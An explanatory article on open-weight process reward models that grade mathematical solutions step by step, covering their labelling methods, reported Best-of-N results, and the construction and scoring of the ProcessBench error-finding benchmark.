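# Open-weight process reward models and the benchmarks that test whether they find errors in mathematical reasoning

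## Reward models that grade each step of a solution

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that grades a worked solution one step at a time. Given a problem and an attempted solution, it scores each step, usually between 0 and 1, with low scores for steps that look wrong. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, where language models write long solutions and an error partway through can make the final answer wrong or, less visibly, leave the answer right but the argument wrong. In 2024 and early 2025, several groups released PRMs with open weights, which anyone could download and run, including Alibaba's Qwen team, the Skywork team at the Chinese company Kunlun, and the RLHFlow and PRIME projects. Two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, were released in December 2024 and January 2025 to test whether such models find the faulty steps.

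A reward model scores the output of another model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. Here the other model, called the policy model, writes solutions. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, or to reward the policy model while it trains.

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Its training labels are easy to produce, because a script can compare each final answer with the answer key. However, a solution that contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer is labeled correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Math-Shepherd* that ORM training data mislabels such solutions, but cite earlier work in which ORMs trained well regardless. A PRM needs a label for every step, which an answer key does not provide.

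### How a PRM scores a step

Layout mostly determines what counts as a step. The Qwen team splits a solution at every double line break (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). The example code that Skywork supplies with its models splits more finely, at single line breaks, and its sample solution to a word problem about duck eggs has about twenty lines. The Math-Shepherd developers solve the same problem in four numbered steps on their model's page.

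A PRM starts out as an ordinary language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token from the text up to that point. An output layer then converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen replace this output layer with a small scoring head, made of two linear layers, that converts the vector at the end of each step into a score. One pass over the text therefore yields all the step scores, and each score depends only on the problem and the solution up to the end of that step.

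Qwen's page for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, one of its smaller PRMs, includes a worked example. The user's code inserts a marker token after each step, and the model's score for the step is the probability it gives at that marker that the step is good. In the sample problem, neighbours put 18 pink flamingos on a lawn. The next day they take away a third of them, paint these white and put them back, and the day after that they add 18 more pink ones. The task is to find how many more pink flamingos than white there are. There are 30 pink and 6 white, so the answer is 24. The sample solution goes wrong in its second step, where it first counts 12 pink flamingos and then 18, and its final answer is 30. The model scores the four steps 0.99, 0.23, 0.68 and 0.94, giving the faulty step by far the lowest score. The last step scores high although its answer is wrong, presumably because its subtraction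 is correct given the numbers from the earlier steps.

Some PRMs keep the original output layer. Wang and colleagues chose two tokens to represent good and bad steps and trained the model to predict one of them at the end of each step. The score is the probability of the good token relative to the bad one. peiyi9979's download page for the model, *math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm*, shows two solutions to the duck-egg problem that differ only in the last step, where one multiplies 9 by 2 and gets 18 and the other gets 17. The first three steps score above 0.99 in both solutions. The last step scores 0.996 in the correct solution and 0.024 in the incorrect one. *OpenR* (2024), a paper on an open-source reasoning framework, uses the same method for its PRM, Math-psa, with a plus or minus sign after each step.

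Training works the same way in both designs when each label is a plain yes or no. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, and r is the model's score for that step, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps of the solution:

L = −Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the step is correct and about 2.30 if it is faulty, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An ORM can use the same formula with a single label y for the whole solution.

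### From step scores to a choice of solution

In Best-of-N, the policy model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the final answer comes from the highest-scoring solution. The usual comparison is majority voting (maj@N), which takes the most common final answer among the N solutions and needs no reward model.

Suppose a model writes five solutions. Three end in 12, with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3; one ends in 15, with a score of 0.8; and one ends in 9, with a score of 0.1. Majority voting returns 12 and Best-of-5 returns 15. A hybrid of the two adds up the scores for each answer and returns 12, which totals 1.0 against 0.8 for 15.

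RLHFlow reports results for both methods on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The policy model Mistral-7B solved 28.4% of the problems on the first attempt. Majority voting over 1,024 attempts raised this to 36.8%, while letting a PRM choose among the same number of attempts raised it to 46.3%. With a stronger policy model, Deepseek-7B, the PRM's advantage was only 0.7 percentage points, with 58.1% against 57.4% for voting.

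Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and a PRM gives several. Three rules for combining them are common. The product of the step scores is the chance that every step is right, if each score is the probability that its step is right and the steps are independent. The minimum treats a solution as no better than its weakest step. The last score ignores everything before the final step. Take two solutions of three steps each, with invented scores:

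| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A ranks higher by the product, but B ranks higher by the minimum and the last score. Skywork averages the step scores instead, which would put A ahead again, by 0.79 to 0.75. The rules differ even more on the flamingo solution, where the product is 0.15, the minimum 0.23 and the last score 0.94. A developer who looked only at the last score would think this wrong solution was a good one.

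Multiplying the step scores also penalises solutions with more steps. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, slightly less than the 0.61 from three steps scored 0.85 each. The ranking therefore depends partly on how finely each solution is divided into steps. Wang and colleagues use the minimum step score, while Zhang and colleagues at Qwen mainly use the product. Which rule suits a PRM depends on where its training labels came from.

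### Where the idea came from

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After cleaning, the researchers had 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 step labels. Both of their reward models made a prediction after every step. They differed mainly in their labels, which recorded whether the steps so far were correct for the PRM and whether the final answer was correct for the ORM.

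The ORM and PRM did about equally well on final answers. When they were used to choose among 96 solutions per problem from the same policy model, with scores summed across solutions with the same answer, the ORM got 14.8% of problems wrong and the PRM 14.1%. Uesato and colleagues also measured trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a faulty step. It was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators.

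A policy model that learned only from final answers, with just five worked examples in its prompt, had a trace error of 12.4% even after an ORM chose among its solutions, compared with 3.8% for a model that learned from human-written solutions and a PRM. The researchers were surprised that the ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They cautioned that this might be specific to the dataset. Still, on easy problems, a reward model seems to have learned from outcome labels much of what it would have learned from step labels.

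In May 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same question on the harder MATH problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. A step gets 1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is not wrong but makes no progress, and −1 if it is wrong.

OpenAI collected the labels in two phases. In the first, labellers often rated several alternative versions of the same step, and could write their own if all of them were wrong. In the second, they rated complete solutions and stopped at the first error. OpenAI used the best PRM it had so far to choose which solutions they saw, a form of active learning that made the labels more useful for training. OpenAI screened labellers with 30 questions, then mixed questions with known labels into their work to check it.

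Labelling one entry in the dataset took more than four and a half minutes, even though the solution goes wrong at its third step. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The first two steps only announce a plan, and the labeller gave each a 0. The third step factorises 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵, and the labeller gave it a −1. The labeller also rated four alternatives to that step, then stopped.

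To have enough training problems, the OpenAI team moved 4,500 problems from the MATH test set into the training set and kept 500 for testing, a subset that became a standard test called MATH500. The team drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem and had each method choose among them. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restate in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, the PRM chose correctly on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM on 72.4%, and majority voting on 69.6%. The PRM led the ORM by nearly six points, compared with less than one on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in their own experiments, suggest that GSM8K problems take fewer steps, so a single grade for the whole solution loses less information.

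### The first open models

OpenAI published the labels, the instructions to labellers and a large set of scored solutions, but did not release the reward model. For that reason, the entry *PRM800K* in MLCommons' catalogue of scientific benchmarks gives the release two points out of five for its reference solution. Anyone could now train a PRM on PRM800K, but its labels cover only MATH problems, and getting more labels of the same kind meant paying more annotators who could check mathematics. Wang and colleagues describe that cost as an obstacle to the whole approach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call human labelling "extremely expensive".

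Interest in PRMs grew further after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues link the growing interest in reinforcement learning for reasoning to that release. That November, Skywork presented its two PRMs as part of a series named Skywork o1 Open.

Most of the early open models avoid new human labels. Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow models use Monte Carlo (MC) estimation, in which a model finishes the solution several times from a given step and the step's label depends on how often the final answer is correct. PRIME-RL, the account that publishes the PRIME project's models, trained its first model, EurusPRM-Stage1, on final-answer labels alone. For the second model, it had two large language models insert subtle errors into correct solutions. Skywork does not state where its labels came from. As of October 2026, step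 labels still came mostly from human annotators or sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026).

Researchers also still use the models in the table below for comparison. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), published in August, compares its own model with Math-Shepherd, Math-psa, the RLHFlow models, Skywork's 7B model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In the table, *VersaPRM* (2025) is the source for the name of Math-psa's base model. Three of the dates come from the hosting company Featherless: *Llama3.1 8B PRM Mistral Data* (2024), *Llama3.1 8B PRM Deepseek Data* (2024) and *EurusPRM Stage2* (2024).

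| Date | Model | Developer | Base model | Source of step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (weights January 2024) | Math-Shepherd | Peking University, DeepSeek-AI and others | Mistral-7B | MC estimation |
| October 2024 | Math-psa | OpenR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | PRM800K, Math-Shepherd's data and OpenR's own automatic labels |
| 2 and 8 November 2024 | Llama3.1-8B-PRM, Mistral-Data and Deepseek-Data versions | RLHFlow | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MC estimation |
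| November 2024 | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 1.5B and 7B | Skywork | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and 7B-Instruct | Not stated |
| December 2024 (paper) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Human labels (PRM800K) |
| 30 December 2024 (Stage 2) | EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2 | PRIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (as reference model) | Final answers; for Stage 2 also errors planted by language models |
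| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B | Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 72B-Instruct | MC estimation, kept only where a language-model judge agrees |

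## How the first open models got step labels without human graders

For Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues labelled steps by Monte Carlo estimation, counting a step as good if a language model could still reach the correct answer from it. This differs from checking whether the step is correct, but a computer can do it without a mathematician's help.

### Labels from sampled completions

The procedure needs a problem with a known answer and a model-written solution to it. A program cuts the solution off after its first step and passes the problem and this fragment to a language model, the completer, which writes N different endings. The program checks the final answer of each ending, then does the same with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. Math-Shepherd uses eight endings per step. If k of the N endings reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

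hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0

soft label = k / N

Take the duck-egg problem again. The ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. Suppose a solution subtracts three eggs for baking instead of four. With invented counts, the labels might look like this:

| Latest step | Endings that reach 18 | Hard label | Soft label |
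|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 = 13 eggs left after breakfast | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 13 − 3 = 10 eggs left after baking | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 10 × 2 = 20 dollars | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The step about baking is wrong, but one of the eight endings corrects the mistake and reaches 18, so the hard label marks the step as good. The soft label of 0.125 is more accurate. If a problem is too hard for the completer, even a correct step can get 0 under both labels, because none of its endings reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues checked 160 labelled steps by hand and found that 86% of the labels were right.

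Wang and colleagues used the resulting PRM both to train a policy model and to choose among its solutions. They trained the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded it after every step instead of only at the end. According to the published version of the paper, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using the PRM to help choose among 256 solutions from the improved model raised accuracy further, to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH. Majority voting over the same 256 solutions, without the PRM, would have produced part of that second gain.

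There is also a label that lies between hard and soft. In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise a language model for drifting far from where it started. Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked out what a partial solution is worth under such a penalty. If c is the share of endings that succeed, their label is

(1/η) ln(1 − c + c·e^η)

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. As η approaches zero, the formula gives the soft label, and as η grows, it approaches the hard one. With η = 2, the breakfast step in the table gets 0.94 and the baking step 0.29.

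Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the three labels by training a version of Llama-3.1-8B on each, with 16 endings per step. Each PRM then picked the best of 16 solutions to each training question, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy model on those picks. Mistral-7B, which started at 28.6% on MATH, reached 30.1% with soft labels, 32.0% with hard labels and 32.8% with the new ones. The order was the same for DeepSeek-7B, but only one point separated the soft labels from the new ones. They suggest that hard labels do well because rounding removes some of the noise in the counts.

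### Finding the first error by binary search

With eight endings for each step, labeling one ten-step solution requires writing 80 extra solutions. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google reduced this work with a method called OmegaPRM. It looks for the first error instead of labeling every step, since OpenAI's earlier work had suggested that labels up to that point are enough to train a PRM. Researchers still often label data this way because, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), correctness can become ambiguous after the first error. For example, the last step of the flamingo solution is a valid subtraction of wrong numbers.

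OmegaPRM finds the first error by binary search. Suppose an eight-step solution has a wrong final answer. The program samples eight endings from the midpoint, after step 4. Two of them reach the correct answer, so it treats the first four steps as sound and searches the second half. Four of eight endings succeed after step 6 but none succeed after step 7, so the program marks step 7 as the first error. This takes 24 endings, while testing every step would take 64. For a solution of M steps and k endings per test, the number of endings grows with k log M instead of kM.

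The saving depends on each test being right. If the completer fails eight times from a correct midpoint, the search continues in the wrong half and labels a correct step as the error. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such mistakes by dropping questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

They also reuse the endings that reach a wrong answer. Such an ending is itself a solution with an error somewhere, so the program can search it too, and each problem grows into a tree of solutions that share their opening steps. The program gives priority to wrong endings that branch off from fragments with a high share of successful endings, because Luo and colleagues expected the model's easily avoidable errors to be the most useful to learn from. One factor in the priority score is 0.5^(1−c), where c is again the share of endings that succeed. This gives 0.92 to a wrong ending if seven of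 eight endings from the same fragment succeed, and 0.55 if only one does. Other terms lower the priority of long endings and raise that of fragments the program has rarely visited.

With the same amount of computing, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and step-by-step testing produced 200,000. The team trained a PRM on a random 1.5 million of the 15 million. Most of Gemini Pro's headline improvement on MATH500, from 51% to 69.4%, came from voting. Majority voting over 64 solutions reached 67.2% without a reward model, and weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels added 0.4 points, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's data added nothing. With Gemma 2 27B as the policy model, majority voting reached 54.7%. Weighting the votes raised this to 58.2% with the PRM trained on OmegaPRM's labels, 57.2% with the one trained on PRM800K and 57.4%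 with the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

The advantage over human labels is hard to interpret, because the datasets differ in size and in which model wrote the solutions. Luo and colleagues also labelled Gemini's own solutions step by step, as in Math-Shepherd, but a PRM trained on those labels did not improve on voting for Gemini either, so having the same model write the solutions was not enough. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies PRMs to mathematics problems with images, calls tree search the most effective way to produce step labels. The results for Gemini and Gemma fit that view, but the margins are small.

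Luo and colleagues also tested the labels directly, on a small set of solutions with known step labels. A PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of the steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that hard labels worked better, but they measured how much a policy model improved when it learned from the PRM's choices. A PRM that classifies steps more accurately won't necessarily improve a policy model more.

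### Step scores from final answers alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, do without step labels and sampled endings altogether. They train an ORM on final answers, but define its score in a way that also yields a score for each step. They call the result an implicit PRM. For a solution y, the score is

r(y) = β log [ π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole solution, given the problem. π_ref(y) is the probability from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. The constant β sets the scale of r, and Yuan and colleagues use 0.05. Training raises r for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for the others, for example with the cross-entropy loss that ordinary ORMs use.

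A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum and r splits into one part for each token. Adding up the parts through step t gives a running score:

q_t = β log [ π_θ(steps 1 to t) / π_ref(steps 1 to t) ]

The reward for step t is the change in the running score, q_t − q_(t−1). If the trained model assigns a step twice the probability that the reference model does, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, and if it assigns half the probability, the reward is about −0.035.

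Any sum can be split into parts, so this alone does not show that the parts measure anything useful. Yuan and colleagues therefore prove that

q_t = β log E[ e^(r(y)/β) ]

where E is the average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution after step t. The proof is short. By definition, e^(r(y)/β) is the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), which equals the ratio for the steps so far times the ratio for the ending. To average the ratio for the ending, one weights each possible ending by its probability under the reference model. That probability cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the trained model's probabilities over all endings, which is 1. Only the ratio for the steps so far remains, and β times its logarithm is q_t.

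Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the same kind of average for their labels, with 1/η in place of β and a check against the answer key in place of the model's own score r. Monte Carlo estimation approximates the average by generating endings, while an implicit PRM computes it by running each of the two models over the solution once. For a given r, the result lies between the plain average over endings, which corresponds to soft labels, and the maximum, which corresponds to hard labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that the result is therefore more accurate than either type of label, since hard labels tend to overestimate a step's value and soft labels tend to underestimate it.

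However, the equation holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the score for the whole solution, but whether that score is any good depends on the training.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They then used Best-of-N on MATH500 with three policy models and N set to 4, 16 and 64. The table gives the average over these nine settings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

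| Reward model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, released model | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without reward training | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd method, trained on the same data as the implicit PRMs | 47.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| RLHFlow, both models | 49.1 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4 |

The implicit PRM's main advantage is that it takes less computing. Its cross-entropy version beat the Math-Shepherd method by only 0.6 points, but the Math-Shepherd method needed 38.8 times as much computing for data collection and training. The second row gives a baseline, an ordinary chat model that ranks solutions by the probability it assigns them. The released Math-Shepherd model did no better than this baseline.

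Choosing from more candidate solutions did not always help. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions, the cross-entropy version scored 70.6% with four candidates and 67.2% with 64. On average, it also did worse than majority voting until the researchers combined the two methods by adding up the scores for each answer.

Further training on Math-Shepherd-style step labels did not improve the implicit PRM. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and another training method might have made better use of them. Reward training made the model much worse at solving problems itself, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falling from 45.2% on MATH500 to 28.6% after cross-entropy training and to 25.8% after DPO. Scoring takes more computing because two models must run, although the researchers could often score without the reference model with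 little or no loss of accuracy.

Other groups have since found more ways to avoid step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several, including FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is correct.

The PRIME project, whose larger aim was reinforcement learning with implicit rewards, released the method as EurusPRM. According to the EurusPRM-Stage2 page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the solutions. Across five benchmarks, EurusPRM-Stage2's picks from 64 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were right 48.9% of the time on average, compared with 46.2% for majority voting. When PRIME's own Eurus-2-7B-SFT wrote the solutions, the picks were right only 31.4% of the time, below both majority voting (38.7%) and a single answer from Eurus-2-7B-SFT (32.2%). Adding up the PRM's scores for each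 answer and choosing the answer with the highest total raised the result to 40.4%. Skywork's 7B model showed a similar pattern on these solutions, with 30.3% for its own picks and 39.6% for summed scores.

### What the other developers released

OpenR used OmegaPRM's method to build training data for an open model, Math-psa. The developers generated more than 500,000 examples with Qwen2.5-Math models and kept about 150,000 after cleaning. The project's Hugging Face account, Open Reasoner, hosts this dataset as MATH-APS. The model's page, Open Reasoner's *Math-psa*, has no description, so users have to consult the paper for training details.

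*OpenR* reports that Math-psa beats the Math-Shepherd model at Best-of-N on MATH500 at every amount of computation tested. The paper also compares the two models on one wrong solution. The problem gives a cubic polynomial f whose roots add up to 49 and asks for the sum of the roots of f(x + 5). Each of the three roots drops by 5, so the answer is 34. The third step of the solution wrongly claims that the shift leaves the sum unchanged, and the fourth concludes that the answer is 49. Math-psa scores these two steps lower (0.593 and 0.182) than Math-Shepherd does (0.788 and 0.665). The example shows what a useful step score looks like, but the developers chose it and do not report how often Math-psa catches such errors.

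RLHFlow made two models, one for solutions written by Mistral-7B and one for solutions written by DeepSeek-7B. The model page credits Math-Shepherd for the labelling method but does not specify whether the labels are hard or soft. RLHFlow describes the data as Mistral-generated in one sentence and links to the Deepseek dataset in the next, so it is unclear which data it used. The page includes the training settings and a link to the full configuration.

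RLHFlow also reports results for ORMs trained for the same two policy models. On MATH, with 1,024 solutions per problem, the Mistral ORM reached 43.6%, about seven points above majority voting and three below the PRM. With DeepSeek's solutions, the ORM reached 52.4%, five points below voting, while the PRM stayed just above voting. On GSM8K, however, the DeepSeek ORM scored slightly higher than the PRM, 93.4% to 93.0%. When RLHFlow used the Mistral-trained PRM on DeepSeek's solutions to MATH problems, it reached 56.9%, slightly below voting, so its large advantage over voting on Mistral's solutions did not carry over to the stronger model's.

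Skywork published the broadest comparison. It had several reward models choose among 64 solutions on seven mathematics benchmarks, two of them in Chinese, with three different policy models. The averages reported by Skywork, in percent, were:

| Method | Skywork-o1-Open-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| Majority voting | 62.9 | 60.2 | 45.1 |
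| Math-psa | 62.9 | 57.6 | 42.1 |
| RLHFlow, Deepseek-Data | 60.1 | 58.8 | 38.0 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 63.9 | 60.7 | 48.2 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 67.3 | 61.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.6 | 63.4 | 56.5 |

Neither Math-psa nor the RLHFlow model beat majority voting with any of the three policy models, though Math-psa tied with it once. Both of Skywork's models beat majority voting with all three. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other PRMs, because Skywork averaged the step scores for all of them, while OpenR's main experiments use the last score. The overall average also weights the benchmarks equally, so one more correct answer on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, raises it by about half a point.

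The best reward model in the table is an ORM from Qwen. It has about ten times as many parameters as the larger Skywork model, so we can't tell from this result whether scoring whole solutions works better than scoring steps. But a user who only wanted right answers and could run a 72B model did not need these PRMs.

Skywork does not describe its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether its lead over the other PRMs came from better labels, more data or something else. The company also tested the 7B model on programming tasks. Having it choose among 64 programs gave better results than a single attempt on LiveCodeBench with all three policy models, but worse results on HumanEval with two of them.

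All of these developers presented their models mainly as a way to pick correct answers. Only PRIME, whose models came out after ProcessBench, included scores on a benchmark for finding faulty steps. Skywork's page lists more results from step-wise evaluation as the first item on its to-do list.

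## ProcessBench and the task of finding the first error

The Qwen team published ProcessBench in December 2024. It contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and human experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. Until then, developers had usually judged a PRM by how much it improved Best-of-N, which also depends on the policy model and counts only final answers. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states its aim as scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems that approach or exceed human ability.

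The model under test receives a problem and a solution whose steps are numbered from 0. It has to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. In the paper's main example, the problem is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small general model, wrote the solution:

| Step | Content | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Yes |
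| 1 | 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Follows from a wrong step |

The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Step 2 therefore changes a cosine of about −0.88 to about +0.88, which leads the solution toward 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The label for this case is 2.

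Step 3, like the last step of the flamingo solution, is valid in itself but depends on an earlier mistake. Graders could disagree about whether to call such a step correct, so the label marks only the first error.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on recent olympiad problems, handles later steps differently. It counts every step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a competition might if only a fully correct solution earned full marks. Yang, He and colleagues, in *Beyond the First Error*, object to the same assumption in PRM training data. Models that reason at length often notice and repair their own mistakes, so correct steps can follow a wrong one. This objection applies less to ProcessBench, because none of its solutions came from a long-reasoning model.

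Zheng and colleagues list four kinds of error: wrong calculations or formulas, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. The last kind makes the standard fairly strict, since a step can count as wrong because of something it leaves out. Annotators could also rely on their own judgement and did not have to say which kind of error they had found.

### How the Qwen team built the benchmark

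The problems come from the public test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to olympiad level. Twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters generated the solutions. Eight were Qwen models and four were from Meta's Llama series. About two-thirds of the solutions in the benchmark came from the Qwen models. The team left the four weakest models out of the two olympiad sets, and the MATH set has no solutions from two of the larger models because of a bug in the team's code.

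These models divide their solutions very differently. Some put a double line break after almost every line, and others write long paragraphs with several deductions in each. The team removed all line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones at logical points without changing the text. It altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

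Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also compared the final answers with the reference answers. The team used these results to balance the benchmark, so the GSM8K set has 200 right and 200 wrong final answers, and each of the other three sets has 500 right and 500 wrong.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated on harder problems they weren't sure how to solve, which made their work slower and less accurate. The team gave them the reference solutions and answers to help, but told them to still check the model's solution step by step.

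Three annotators first examined each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It also discarded a small group, under 1%, in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators found no error, so every solution in ProcessBench with a wrong final answer has a marked error. In all, the team discarded about 30% of solutions.

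| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Solutions without an error | 193 | 406 | 339 | 241 |
| Average steps, faulty solutions | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Average steps, correct solutions | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| First three annotators agreed, faulty solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators agreed, correct solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

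Most first errors come early, often in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and steps 1 to 5 for the olympiad sets.

### How reliable the labels are

The agreement rates in the table cover only the 3,400 solutions that the team kept. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of these. They disagreed on nearly all of the discarded solutions, so their agreement rate across all the solutions they annotated was about 46%.

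Annotators can disagree about whether a solution contains an error or about where the error is, and Zheng and colleagues do not separate the two. A later study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), suggests that location is harder to agree on. Six annotators marked the first false step in 18 model-written solutions to difficult physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised the second figure to 64%. If mathematicians behave similarly, many of the wrong labels in ProcessBench will be off by a step or two.

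The three-vote rule removes many doubtful cases. A nine-step solution has ten possible labels, so three people are unlikely to pick the same one by chance. But the rule also removes problems that are hard to grade, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the selection. Discussion between annotators might have kept some of these problems in the dataset. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a logic and science benchmark with a similar first-error task, annotators who disagreed saw each other's labels and reasons. The discard rate was about 15%, although the subjects differ from ProcessBench's.

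Giving annotators the reference answer may also have affected the labels. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on language models that checked physics solutions. Knowing the correct answer raised the share of faulty solutions the models flagged by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement when the final answer was right and a step was wrong. The ProcessBench annotators were people, and they had a full reference solution as well as the answer, so they may have reacted differently. If they reacted the same way, they will have missed some errors in solutions with correct final answers.

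No other group appears to have published a full re-annotation of ProcessBench, but models that never saw the labels provide a partial check. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports testing a language-model judge on 200 cases from the GSM8K and MATH sets. On the 100 faulty solutions, the judge picked the labelled step 85 times and came within one step of it 94 times. The test was meant to validate the judge, but the result also limits how many of these labels can be badly wrong, unless the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes.

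There is similar evidence for the harder sets. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model in the original tests, chose the labelled step in 74.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions without seeing a reference solution. This much agreement would be very unlikely if a large share of the labels were arbitrary. The remaining 25% presumably include mistakes by both the model and the annotators, which the benchmark scores cannot separate.

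### From verdicts to a score

ProcessBench uses two accuracies for each set. The first is the share of faulty solutions for which the model returns exactly the labelled step, so noticing that something is wrong but naming the wrong step earns nothing. The second is the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on correct)

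ProcessBench's F1 score differs from the usual F1 in machine learning, which combines precision and recall. The overall score is the plain average of the four sets' F1 scores, so each of the 400 GSM8K cases counts two and a half times as much as a case from another set.

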